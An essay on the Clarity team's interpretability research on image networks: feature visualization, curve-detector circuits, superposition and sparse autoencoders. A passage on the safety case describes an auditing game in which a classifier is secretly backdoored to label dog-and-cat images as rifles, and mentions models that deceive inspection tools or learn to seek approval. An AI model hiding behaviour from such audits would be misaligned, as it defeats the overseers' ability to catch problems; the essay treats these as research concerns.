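# OpenAI's Clarity team and its interpretability research, 2018 to 2021

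## The team, its purpose and its move to Anthropic

The Clarity team, led by Chris Olah, was a research group at OpenAI that tried between 2018 and 2021 to work out how neural networks recognize images. The team went through one network neuron by neuron, asking what each neuron responds to and how the connections between neurons produce that response. Most other attempts to explain neural networks at the time aimed at a short account of what a whole network does. The team published many of its results in *Distill*, an online journal that Olah had helped found. In December 2020 Olah left to help start Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors, where he began applying the same approach to language models. Researchers now call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts Olah among the first people to attempt it systematically.

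A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each neuron in a layer takes the numbers coming out of the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

$$a = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_i w_i x_i\Big)$$

Here the $x_i$ are the inputs, the $w_i$ are the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $a$ is the neuron's activation. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's final output is mostly right. In an image classifier, the first inputs are pixels and the final output is a score for each category on a fixed list. The classifiers discussed here apply the same weights at every position in the image, so "neuron" means one detector together with all its copies across the image, which engineers also call a channel. By this count, the 2014 classifier that the team mainly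 studied, called InceptionV1 or GoogLeNet, has about 10,000 neurons, few enough for a handful of people to look at all of them.

### From Google Brain to OpenAI

Before OpenAI, Olah spent four years at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. In 2015 he was second author of the announcement of DeepDream, a technique that exaggerates whatever patterns a network detects in a picture and was briefly famous for its hallucinatory images of dogs. Several of his early attempts to understand networks failed, as he described in a 2021 podcast interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. One used topology to follow how a network bends its data, but it did not scale past trivial cases. Another tried to reduce a layer's activations to a few dimensions. He ended up with a method he called "almost stupidly simple", which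 was to find out what each neuron does and then how the neurons connect.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the team's series on circuits (sets of features and the weights connecting them), describes who did what. Olah made the first attempts to explain neurons by their weights in 2018 and built tools for it. Gabriel Goh extended this work, explained several neurons, and found the first recurring wiring pattern, in which negative weights make a neuron more specialized. Nick Cammarata then moved to much larger circuits and did the detailed work on neurons that detect curves. He also brought in ideas from systems biology, where researchers look for recurring patterns in networks of genes. Ludwig Schubert, who had already worked with Olah on visualization, studied neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture. Schubert, Cammarata, Michael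 Petrov and Shan Carter built software. The essay mentions Chelsea Voss only in its acknowledgements, for conversation and references on systems biology. In 2021 she was first author of articles on how to display weights and on how separate branches of a network specialize.

### Drawing what a neuron responds to

A weight is hard to interpret without knowing what the neurons at both ends respond to. This is easy in the first layer, because the inputs are the red, green and blue values of pixels. Olah told 80,000 Hours that papers often print first-layer weights but almost never print any others. For deeper layers, researchers can collect dataset examples, which are real images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. But a neuron that fires on photographs of dog heads might be responding to the head, an ear, fur, or something else that tends to appear alongside dogs.

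Feature visualization is a way around this. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, set out the method in detail. Begin with an image $x$ of random noise, and let $A_z(x)$ be neuron $z$'s activation added up over all positions $(i,j)$. Because the network is differentiable, one can calculate for every pixel how a small change would alter $A_z$. Nudge all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeat:

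$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\,\nabla_x A_z(x_k), \qquad A_z(x)=\sum_{i,j} a_{i,j,z}(x)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Left at that, the method fails. It produces a field of high-frequency speckle which activates the neuron very strongly and looks like nothing in a photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought these patterns closely related to adversarial examples, images that someone has altered slightly so as to fool a network.

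The image therefore needs constraints. Blurring it at every step, or penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, removes the speckle but also discourages real edges. Restricting the search to pictures that a second, generative network can produce gives the most photographic results, though it becomes hard to tell which network contributed what. A gentler option is to require that the image still activate the neuron after a small random shift, rotation or rescaling $t$, which changes the objective to

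$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_t\big[A_z(t(x))\big]$$

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used this last option for most of their pictures, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescalings of up to 5 percent, over 2,560 steps. They also optimized the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, scaling them so that coarse and fine patterns had equal energy. This helped a great deal, but they were not sure whether it only sped up the search or also led to different images.

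The method shows what causes a neuron to activate, because everything in the final image is there to raise the activation, apart from what the constraints added. But it shows only one extreme case, which can mislead. For a neuron midway through InceptionV1, the basic procedure produced something like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The researchers then optimized several images together, adding a term that pushed their textures apart, and some of the new images had no eyes. This suggested that the neuron was really responding to fur. The dataset examples supported this, and one showed a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of a dog. For another neuron, the method produced cats, foxes and cars. The team later called neurons like this one polysemantic, and they became its most persistent problem.

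Alexander Mordvintsev had written the code behind these experiments. He, Olah and Schubert turned it into Lucid, an open-source library that let other researchers make the same kind of pictures.

### The case for safety

Olah told 80,000 Hours that looking inside a system might reveal problems that no one had thought to test for. He said a system could do the right thing in every test for the wrong reasons, for example because it had learned to win approval rather than to help, and nobody would know until it met a new situation.

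The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave a fuller, second-hand version in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence), which he wrote after talking at length with Olah. Hubinger (2019) warned that everything in it was his own interpretation. Olah replied that it was a pretty accurate description of his views and that much of the thinking belonged to his colleagues.

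According to Hubinger, Olah ranked auditing first among the uses of interpretability. Developers would inspect a model before release and, if they found it had learned something dangerous, discard it and train another. The team practised with an "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher must find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Hubinger said this sort of auditing helps as long as the model is not actively deceiving the tools. The game cannot test that case, because an altered image classifier does nothing to hide the change.

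The next use of interpretability was deliberate design, in which engineers improve models by understanding them rather than by trial and error. Olah expected that seeing this done would also make people wary of models built without such understanding, just as people who have seen someone calculate the loads on a bridge would be alarmed by a bridge built without calculations. Interpretability might also let trainers give feedback on how a model reached its answer, although this training could produce models that only look good under inspection.

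The most unusual idea was "microscope AI", a term Cammarata coined. Researchers would train a model to predict data, never let it act, and study its internals to find out what it had learned about the world. Applied to Google Translate, for example, this would give them access to all the linguistic knowledge in the system rather than just its translations. Olah found this vision beautiful. According to Hubinger, he also agreed that microscopes would probably lose out to systems that act, so he put most of his hope in other approaches.

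By 2021 Olah had a list of ways the research could still help if it fell short of its full ambition. At best, people would understand a powerful system completely and could be confident that nothing in it was unsafe. Failing that, they might understand one important part, such as its social reasoning, well enough to tell whether it was being manipulative at a given moment. If that failed too, inspection might catch some problems with some probability, which would still give developers a chance to start over. Even if nobody trusted the tools on the final, most powerful system, problems caught in earlier systems would give society a sense of how common such problems are. Olah thought concrete examples of unsafe systems would also make it easier to persuade people to act.

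### Objections and replies

Readers of Hubinger's post raised several doubts, including that understanding networks would help people build stronger ones. Hubinger reported that Olah accepted this downside and bet that the benefits were larger. One reader argued that knowing what a particular trained model computes is good for safety, whereas knowing why one architecture beats another mostly improves capabilities. The team replied that the first kind of knowledge might well lead to the second, but had so far produced little of it. In InceptionV1, for instance, the neurons for curved three-dimensional surfaces all form in one place, which suggests adding neurons there, but someone else had got much better results by trying a dozen architectural changes more or less at random.

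Another reader asked what it would mean to turn a network into human-readable code, as Olah hoped to do, and whether the code would be faithful to the network. A team member replied that the test was whether the code could replace the network with no loss of accuracy. Many explanation methods offer loose approximations, which would fail this test.

Another worry was that success on image classifiers would not carry over to models that use language, plan, or are very large. Olah called this reasonable, but answered that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to understand vision models, and that critics should be careful about moving the goalposts. This shows only that pessimists have been wrong before. He told 80,000 Hours that the objection that scared him most was size. The largest circuit anyone had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language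 models had hundreds of billions. He had some grounds for hope. Recurring patterns could reduce the work (symmetry among the curve detectors had simplified that circuit about fiftyfold), larger structures might show researchers where to look, and society could pay a thousand people to do audits. He also suspected that stronger models have cleaner features, at least up to roughly human level. He was less drawn to automating the analysis, partly for aesthetic reasons and partly because it would build one immature technique on another.

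Olah argued in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that his job was easier than a neuroscientist's, so interpretability might succeed even though many more people have studied brains for decades and nobody would claim to understand one. He could record every neuron's response to millions of images, without noise, and return to the same neurons the next day. He could also read every weight in an artificial network, whereas a neuroscientist who mapped every connection in a brain would still not know the connections' strengths. Because the network reuses weights across the image, there are far fewer neurons to study. The early layers of InceptionV1, generously defined, have about 1,000, compared with about 150 million in the first visual area of the human cortex. Researchers can use feature visualization to separate causes from correlations, they can delete or edit any neuron, and they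 can all work on identical copies of the same network.

These advantages are real, but they mostly concern access. Researchers still need a way to divide a layer's activity into meaningful parts, which polysemantic neurons make difficult. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Olah wrote that he had once thought the comparison with brains superficial but changed his mind because his team kept finding things inside networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains. Neuroscientists became interested in this work too, and he later gave a keynote at the neuroscience conference Cosyne, which a participant wrote up in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*.

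### Distill

Work like this fits badly into an ordinary machine learning paper, which typically reports a better score on a benchmark. The editors of Distill, which ran from 2016 to 2021, wanted explanations, visualizations and interactive diagrams to count as scientific contributions, and offered $10,000 prizes for outstanding examples. In a second interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah said he also wanted to reduce "research debt", the burden that badly explained results place on their readers.

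The journal tried a new format, the thread, for the circuits work. A thread collected short articles on one narrow topic and critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields. There was also an open Slack channel for discussion and recruiting newcomers. The editors described the contents of the thread as early, exploratory research.

On 2 July 2021 Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus, which became indefinite. Olah and Cammarata drafted the announcement with Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam. They no longer believed in the journal's founding theory, that unconventional work needed a formal venue. They wrote that open-minded institutions took good unconventional work seriously wherever it appeared, and that a journal's name did not persuade conservative ones. In their view, the enormous effort and rare mix of scientific and design skill that the articles required held authors back more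 than the lack of a venue did. Volunteer editors had sometimes spent more than 50 hours improving a single submission before having to accept or reject the work of the person they had been coaching, and several burned out.

Distill's editors also published in their own journal. In 2018 they expected such conflicts of interest to fade as the editorial team grew (Distill, 2018). In 2021 they were still defending the practice and holding back some of their own articles because of how it looked. This matters when judging the Circuits articles, because Olah helped run the journal that published them. Independent acting editors could handle a given decision, but the more convincing check on the team's claims is that the networks are public and anyone can examine the same neurons.

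### The departure

Olah led the team until December 2020, and much of its work came out after he left. In 2021 the team published Cammarata's reconstruction of the curve circuit, Voss's two articles, Petrov's study of striped patterns in final-layer weights, and the paper on neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions.

When Olah spoke to 80,000 Hours that year, Anthropic had 17 people and no office. He had joined a company that would build large models itself because such models behave differently from small ones. Some would answer a question correctly in one phrasing and falsely in another, a problem that hardly arises in a model too weak to be coherent. He estimated that safety researchers who waited for other people's models would work one to three years behind. He granted that Anthropic might speed up a race, but argued that the large models were coming regardless.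 His argument depends mostly on that last premise, which a newcomer to the race has an obvious interest in believing.

The group split up. Carter also went to Anthropic, where he co-authored its 2023 work on extracting features from language models. OpenAI's GPT-4 report of the same year lists Goh, Petrov and Voss as contributors. Cammarata is an author on a June 2026 paper from Goodfire, an interpretability company.

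The term "mechanistic interpretability" dates from around the time of the move. In the 2021 interview Olah used it to distinguish his approach from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier's answer, and mentioned that some people would call his approach transparency. He was then just starting on language models and had worked out a couple of simple circuits. In December 2021 Anthropic's researchers opened the Transformer Circuits thread, a successor to the Circuits series named after the type of network behind modern language models. In June 2022 Olah defined the term by analogy in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. A network's weights are like a compiled program whose source code is missing, its activations are like the program's memory, and the researcher reverse-engineers the program by working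 out what the memory stores. A programmer doing this first has to decide which parts of memory make up each variable. Olah conceded that many neurons in a network don't correspond to a single variable, although that is the natural guess.

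## Curve detectors: reading an algorithm from a network's weights

Whether anyone can read a trained network like a program depends on what its neurons stand for, and in 2020 researchers disagreed about that. Some took meaningful neurons almost for granted. Others suspected that an apparent dog detector was really responding to texture, or to patterns that people cannot see. Olah and colleagues, in *Zoom In*, took a side by making three claims, which they called speculative:

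- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and tasks (universality).

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" models its list of claims about neural networks on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

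One well-studied example can provide much of the evidence for features and circuits, although testing universality takes many networks. The team chose ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, that seem to detect curves. Each responds to arcs with a radius of around 60 pixels in its own preferred orientation. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges, which almost everyone agreed that networks detect. They are also easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the input that the team could trace every connection back to the pixels.

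### Do the neurons detect curves?

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) split this question into several in *Curve Detectors*. They asked whether the neurons fire because of curves or because of something that accompanies curves, whether the neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, whether they have a second function, and whether the family covers every orientation. No single experiment could answer all of these questions, so the team offered seven kinds of evidence, four from the neurons' responses to images and three from the weights.

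Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the team added a term that rewarded variety. Since the optimization starts from noise, this is evidence that the neurons aren't just responding to something that accompanies curves in photographs. It also makes it unlikely that anything else activates them as strongly. But the method doesn't test what causes moderate activations.

The team sampled dataset images at every level of activation for one neuron, 3b:379. Clear arcs produced the strongest activations, and arcs that were too flat or slightly tilted produced weak ones. Straight lines gave values near zero. The most negative values, before negatives were set to zero, came from arcs more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. Many of the strongest images showed clocks, so the examples alone couldn't rule out a clock detector. The team therefore multiplied each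 activation in the previous layer by its weight into 3b:379 to get that input's exact contribution to the sum, then visualized the contributions. The visualizations showed that the curves in the images accounted for the firing.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. His labels matched the strong activations well. But strong activations are rare. The neuron fires at only 11 percent of positions, and usually weakly. The team therefore weighted each activation level $a$ by its contribution to the neuron's average output:

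$$\text{share due to curves}=\frac{\int a\,p(a)\,P(\text{curve}\mid a)\,da}{\int a\,p(a)\,da}$$

Here $p(a)$ is how often the activation occurs and $P(\text{curve}\mid a)$ is the fraction of images at that level that Cammarata labelled as curves or imperfect curves. The share came to 55 percent. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. Cammarata had stared at so many curves that he began to see afterimages, and the contribution pictures revealed faint arcs he had missed. The team may well be right, but they used the neuron's own inputs to overrule the human labels meant to check it.

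Drawings gave the team more control. Simple arcs at the right orientation produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, and colour made little difference. When the team gradually rounded off a sharp corner, the activation rose, which is hard to explain if the neuron responds to any shape with roughly the right orientation. The neuron does still respond somewhat to straight edges. Barely visible changes in an arc could also shift the activation by several standard deviations, so someone could probably fool these neurons on purpose.

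The team then rotated photographs that activated one of the neurons. As that neuron's activation fell, the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose, so the ten are rotated versions of one detector. There were gaps in their coverage, two of them large. The team noted that "double curve" detectors in the same layer, which respond to two quite different orientations, help fill these gaps.

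The evidence from the weights mostly concerns whether the neurons have a second function. In the incoming weights, the team found a method for detecting curves and no sign that anything else makes the neurons fire, though it did not understand many of the smaller weights. Neurons in the next layer that rely on curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as one would expect. The team also wrote its own weights for a curve detector, and they worked. Given these tests, any second trigger would have to be rare or weak.

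### How far to trust a synthetic image

Other researchers have since tested feature visualization. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people images that activate an InceptionV1 neuron strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. People chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic images made by feature visualization, and 92 percent with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included as a baseline. Guessing would give 50 percent. Feature visualization therefore helped people, but less than the simpler method of collecting example photographs.

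Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) went further in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*. They built networks in which feature visualization produces arbitrary pictures unrelated to what the neurons do on photographs. This is possible because a network can process synthetic images differently from natural ones, and the researchers found evidence that ordinary networks do so too. A synthetic image contains something that activates the neuron during optimization, but that may not be what activates it on photographs.

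The case for the curve detectors still holds despite this, because the photographs, the drawings and the weights all support the same conclusion. I would be less sure of the team's quicker judgements if they didn't also rest on varied evidence. Olah (2020) estimated in his workshop slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well, after examining thousands with a range of techniques. Few of them can have had as much attention as the curve family, which took months instead of the week the team had expected. *Curve Detectors* defends quicker work by arguing that feature visualizations and dataset examples usually reveal a neuron's main function at a glance, but that argument relies on the method that the later experiments put in doubt.

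### The circuit

The layer before mixed3b contains line detectors and a cruder set of curve detectors. Each mixed3b curve detector takes input from these across a 5×5 grid of positions. Before the cut at zero, the value of the detector with orientation $\theta$ at position $p$ is

$$z_\theta(p)=b+\sum_{\phi}\sum_{\delta}W_{\phi\to\theta}(\delta)\,a_\phi(p+\delta)+\dots$$

where $a_\phi$ is the activation of the early curve detector with orientation $\phi$, $\delta$ runs over the 25 grid positions, and the dots stand for lines and other inputs. When $\phi$ and $\theta$ match, the positive weights in the grid themselves form an arc, surrounded by zeros and small negative numbers. Every early detector that finds a matching piece of curve along this arc raises the sum. For early detectors with the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve bending the wrong way lowers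 it. If the two orientations are close but not equal, the weights are often larger on the side of the arc where they agree best.

These grids simplify the network slightly. InceptionV1 computes this step in two stages, first reducing its input to fewer channels and then applying the 5×5 weights. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two stages together, which ignores that the network sets negative values to zero between them.

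The weights also rotate with the detector. If one turns both neurons by an angle $\alpha$, the grid turns with them, approximately:

$$W_{\phi+\alpha\to\theta+\alpha}(R_\alpha\delta)\approx W_{\phi\to\theta}(\delta)$$

where $R_\alpha$ rotates a grid position by $\alpha$. The team called this equivariance and devoted an article to it, *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020). The architecture forces a network to reuse weights at different positions, but nothing in it forces the same for rotations; training produced that symmetry. It means that someone who has worked out one curve detector has largely worked out the other nine.

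Reflection symmetry allows a similar simplification in later layers. InceptionV1 has one chain of neurons for dog heads facing left and a mirror-image chain for heads facing right. The two chains inhibit each other over three layers, then feed into neurons that respond to heads facing either way. Olah reported that when the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. The team had predicted this specific failure from the wiring, so the result is unlikely to be a coincidence.

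Such patterns would be very hard to find in raw numbers, because a single mixed3b neuron can have 6,400 weights, a 5×5 grid for each of the 256 neurons in the layer before it. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team made these weights readable. Each neuron is labelled with its feature visualization, much as a programmer gives a variable a descriptive name, and a small coloured grid shows the weights between two labelled neurons. Researchers can set the grids for a whole family side by side, which makes the rotation obvious, or multiply weights through intermediate layers to link neurons that are further apart. However, a misleading label will lead people to misread every weight attached to it.

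### Rebuilding it by hand

If the team had understood the circuit, it should have been able to write one. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits* for the whole path from pixels to curves. Filters for fine stripes feed into crude line detectors, which feed into detectors for lines and early curves, which feed into the final curve detectors. Olah wrote a small Python program that used this description to set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, without copying the trained values.

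The artificial detectors responded to drawn curves roughly as the natural ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. They worked less well on varied colours and textures, which the trained network handles through many additional connections. Neel Nanda writes in *200 COP in MI*, his list of concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability, that the team also put the hand-coded neurons into InceptionV1 and "(mostly)" recovered its original performance. He gives no figure, and one of his open problems is to measure how much performance can be recovered.

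This is the best evidence in the series that someone has understood part of a network. It shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves in much the same way as the trained neurons do. The trained neurons may also do something else, which the word "mostly" allows for.

The work was also slow. When Olah spoke to 80,000 Hours, he called this circuit of about 50,000 parameters the largest anyone had carefully understood, and InceptionV1 alone has several million. He hoped to close the gap partly by using symmetries like the rotation above, though rotation helps only where features come in rotated copies. In the 2020 slides he had also suggested studying the differences between networks, so that nobody would have to start again with each new model. He argued that small circuits were worth studying anyway because people easily fool themselves about neural networks, and they can check a small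 circuit. That is a good reason to begin with curves, but it is little evidence that the method will work on a large model.

### Neurons that respond to several things

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are a more basic obstacle to interpreting InceptionV1. Neuron 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Feature visualization produced whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, so the neuron isn't just detecting a shape shared by headlights and eyes. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which can't be interpreted one at a time.

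A car circuit suggested how such neurons arise. In layer mixed4c, one neuron detects cars by combining windows at the top of its receptive field with wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no equally clean car detector, and the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Because the network had already separated cars from everything else, a failure to distinguish cars from dogs cannot explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They thought it saved neurons and did little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appeared together.

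A small example shows the trade-off. Suppose a layer has two neurons, so that its activations are points in a plane, and the network needs to store three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1=(1,0),\qquad d_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad d_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A later layer reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. (This example allows negative activations, which real InceptionV1 neurons never output.) When only the first feature is active, the activations are $d_1$ and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero gives the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. When the first two are active, the activations are $d_1+d_2$ and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half strength. When all three are active, the directions cancel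 and every reading is zero.

How much this interference matters depends on how often features are active together. If each is active on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, then only about one in a hundred of the inputs with any active feature has more than one. Two neurons can therefore represent three features with only rare interference. Larger layers can represent many more features per neuron, because a space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. However, a researcher who examines the neurons one by one will find that each mixes several features.

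### From superposition to sparse autoencoders

Olah continued working on this problem at Anthropic. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues there trained tiny networks to represent many features with a few neurons. The networks kept only the most important features when features were often active, but fit in extra ones when features were rarely active. They placed these features in regular arrangements, including the triangle above.

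That suggested a way to undo the packing. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions $d_i$, usually many more than the layer has neurons, and rewrites each set of activations $x$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$x\approx \hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,\qquad \text{minimizing}\quad \|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|f_i(x)|$$

The first term of the loss rewards accuracy. The second penalizes the total strength $f_i$ of the features in use, so most of them stay at zero. In 2023 Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *Towards Monosemanticity* to split a 512-neuron layer of a small language model into thousands of features, most of them much easier to interpret than the neurons. Cunningham and colleagues reported similar results the same year. The method builds on the first claim of *Zoom In*, that features are directions, and searches for directions that need not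 line up with individual neurons.

The standing of sparse autoencoders has become less secure. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by researchers from many of the field's main groups, listed large reconstruction errors among their problems, along with their failure to explain how features relate to one another geometrically. In March 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after simpler probes did better at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to detect one chosen property. Nanda later told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". But probes find only what a researcher already knows to look for, and according to *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs et al., 2026), sparse autoencoders were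 still the most widely used way of taking activations apart in June 2026.

### Back to the curves

Because so much is already known about the curve detectors, they are a good test for these newer methods. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers. In mixed3b, the autoencoders recovered features that closely match the known curve neurons, as well as curve detectors at several orientations missing from the original family. The network stores these missing detectors across several neurons rather than in single ones, as superposition predicts.

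The autoencoder split one of the double-curve neurons, 3b:359, mainly into three features. Two respond to single curves, one for each of the neuron's orientations, and the third still responds to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an autoencoder error, so she trained two more autoencoders with heavier sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature shrank and the single-curve features grew. She presented these results as early examples rather than a systematic survey. She had also trained on only one branch of mixed3b and later found that many features in the layer spread across branches, so her autoencoders will have missed some of the superposition.

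Two years later Fel and colleagues, including Cammarata, re-examined the same neurons and argued that the separate curve detectors, old and new, are parts of a single object. As a curve turns through 360 degrees, the layer's activations trace a closed loop. A single direction lies close to only part of the loop, so a sparse autoencoder covers the loop with many features, each responding to a narrow range of orientations. On this view, the number of curve features depends as much on the autoencoder as on the network.

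Their alternative groups directions into blocks. It penalizes the number of active blocks but lets the values inside an active block vary freely. On artificial data with a known structure, blocks accounted for 93 to 97 percent of the variance in each component, compared with about 53 percent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. In InceptionV1, a single block stayed active for curves of every orientation.

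They had given this block 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs, and checked how it used them. They fed the network drawn curves at every orientation $\theta$ and split the block's contribution $m(\theta)$ into Fourier modes, which are waves that repeat a whole number of times per turn:

$$m(\theta)=m_0+\sum_{\omega\ge1}\big(u_\omega\cos\omega\theta+v_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big)$$

The first three modes account for 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variance, or 89 percent in total. The first distinguishes every orientation. The second has the same value for a curve and for that curve rotated by half a turn, and Fel and colleagues use it to explain why some families of curve-related neurons repeat after half a turn. The third repeats every 120 degrees. Enough waves can describe any loop, so the informative result is that only three account for most of the variance. The researchers compared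 this concentration with a random baseline to check that it was unusual.

This weakens the claim that features are directions but doesn't overturn the work on individual neurons. Each curve neuron still takes a weighted sum of its inputs and responds to curves near one orientation, as the seven kinds of evidence indicated. But it no longer seems right to call each of those directions a fundamental unit. Orientation varies continuously, and the ten neurons and the larger number of autoencoder features are different ways of dividing it. The Clarity team had partly recognized this. It described the neurons as a family from the start, and *Zoom In* credits the neuroscientist Brian Wandell with pressing the point in 2019.

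Blocks also rest on assumptions. Fel and colleagues hypothesize that activations are sums of points on a few low-dimensional surfaces, but some features may be single directions. Their method also decomposes only activations, not weights, so it does not replace the hand-built circuit as an account of how InceptionV1 computes a curve. That account is still in terms of neurons.

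## Do different networks learn the same features?

The work on curve detectors concerns one family of neurons in one network. How far its findings apply elsewhere depends on universality, the claim that different networks form similar features and circuits. Olah and colleagues thought circuits research could survive in a different form if universality turned out to be false. Researchers would have to pick a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year" if the claim mostly failed. If it held in the strongest sense, they could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features and use it on every new model.

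By 2020 the team had seen two families of neurons, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, in the image classifiers AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or smooth texture on the other. A couple of such low-level features had also appeared in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of the usual ImageNet. The team called this evidence anecdotal.

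Earlier researchers had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but correlated neurons need not detect the same thing. Suppose fur covers 6 percent of image patches and dogs' bodies cover 5 percent, all of them furry. A perfect fur detector $f$ and a perfect dog-body detector $g$, each outputting 1 or 0, then have a correlation of

$$\rho=\frac{P(f,g)-P(f)P(g)}{\sqrt{P(f)(1-P(f))\,P(g)(1-P(g))}}=\frac{0.05-0.003}{\sqrt{0.0564\times 0.0475}}\approx 0.91$$

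although a fur coat on a hanger would activate only the first. Stronger proof would start with features that researchers have tested carefully enough to rule out such look-alikes, and show that those features form in many networks. To establish shared circuits as well, researchers would have to find matching features over several layers and show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

### A catalogue and a microscope

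Comparing networks requires a list of the features in one of them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made such a list in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), sorting the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families. The first layer has mostly colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or stripe at one orientation. Neurons in the second layer still respond if the edge shifts slightly or its light and dark sides are swapped. About a quarter of the neurons in the third layer detect lines. The fourth layer, mixed3a, has detectors for triangles, small circles and the absence of colour, and the fifth, mixed3b, adds detectors for spirals, parted fur, object boundaries and crude heads.

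The team suspected that some families were real groupings but said it had grouped others for convenience, and it had spent only a few minutes on many of the neurons. The same families seemed to recur in other models, though not identically. InceptionV1's first-layer filters are messier than those of other networks, probably because the training methods of 2014 barely adjusted the early layers. Net Dissect automatically labels neurons by the concepts they correlate with. In a real case of the fur problem from the catalogue, it matched one mixed3b neuron to cats, while the team thought the neuron detected whiskers pointing left.

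In April 2020 OpenAI released Microscope, a website with visualizations of every significant layer and neuron in eight commonly studied vision models (the announcement also gives the number as nine). Making the same visualizations with Lucid could take hundreds of hours of GPU time for whole networks. Each neuron had its own link, so readers checking the team's account of the car detector in mixed4c could open that neuron (4c:447), its wheel detector (4b:373) and its window detector (4b:237). The pictures can support the labels "wheel" and "window", but readers need the weights to confirm that the car detector uses those neurons. While browsing, the team also found things it hadn't been looking for, including high-low frequency detectors.

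### High-low frequency detectors

Curve detectors in a network were no great surprise, since biologists had already found them in animals, but nobody on the team had expected neurons that compare levels of detail. Schubert and colleagues found fifteen in mixed3a and described them in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021). A typical trigger is a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background. The neurons also fire where an MP3 player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen, so they detect the change in detail whether or not an object ends there.

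The researchers worked out the construction by factorizing the weights. For earlier neuron $i$, detector $n$ and grid position $\delta$, they found approximately

$$W_{i\to n}(\delta)\approx h_i\,S_n(\delta)+l_i\,T_n(\delta),\qquad h_i,\,l_i\ge 0$$

The $h_i$ pick out a group of earlier neurons that respond to fine texture at any orientation, and the $l_i$ pick out a group that responds to coarse texture. All fifteen detectors use the same two groups but differ in the layouts $S_n$ and $T_n$. Within each detector, these layouts are nearly opposite, so coarse texture inhibits the detector where fine texture excites it.

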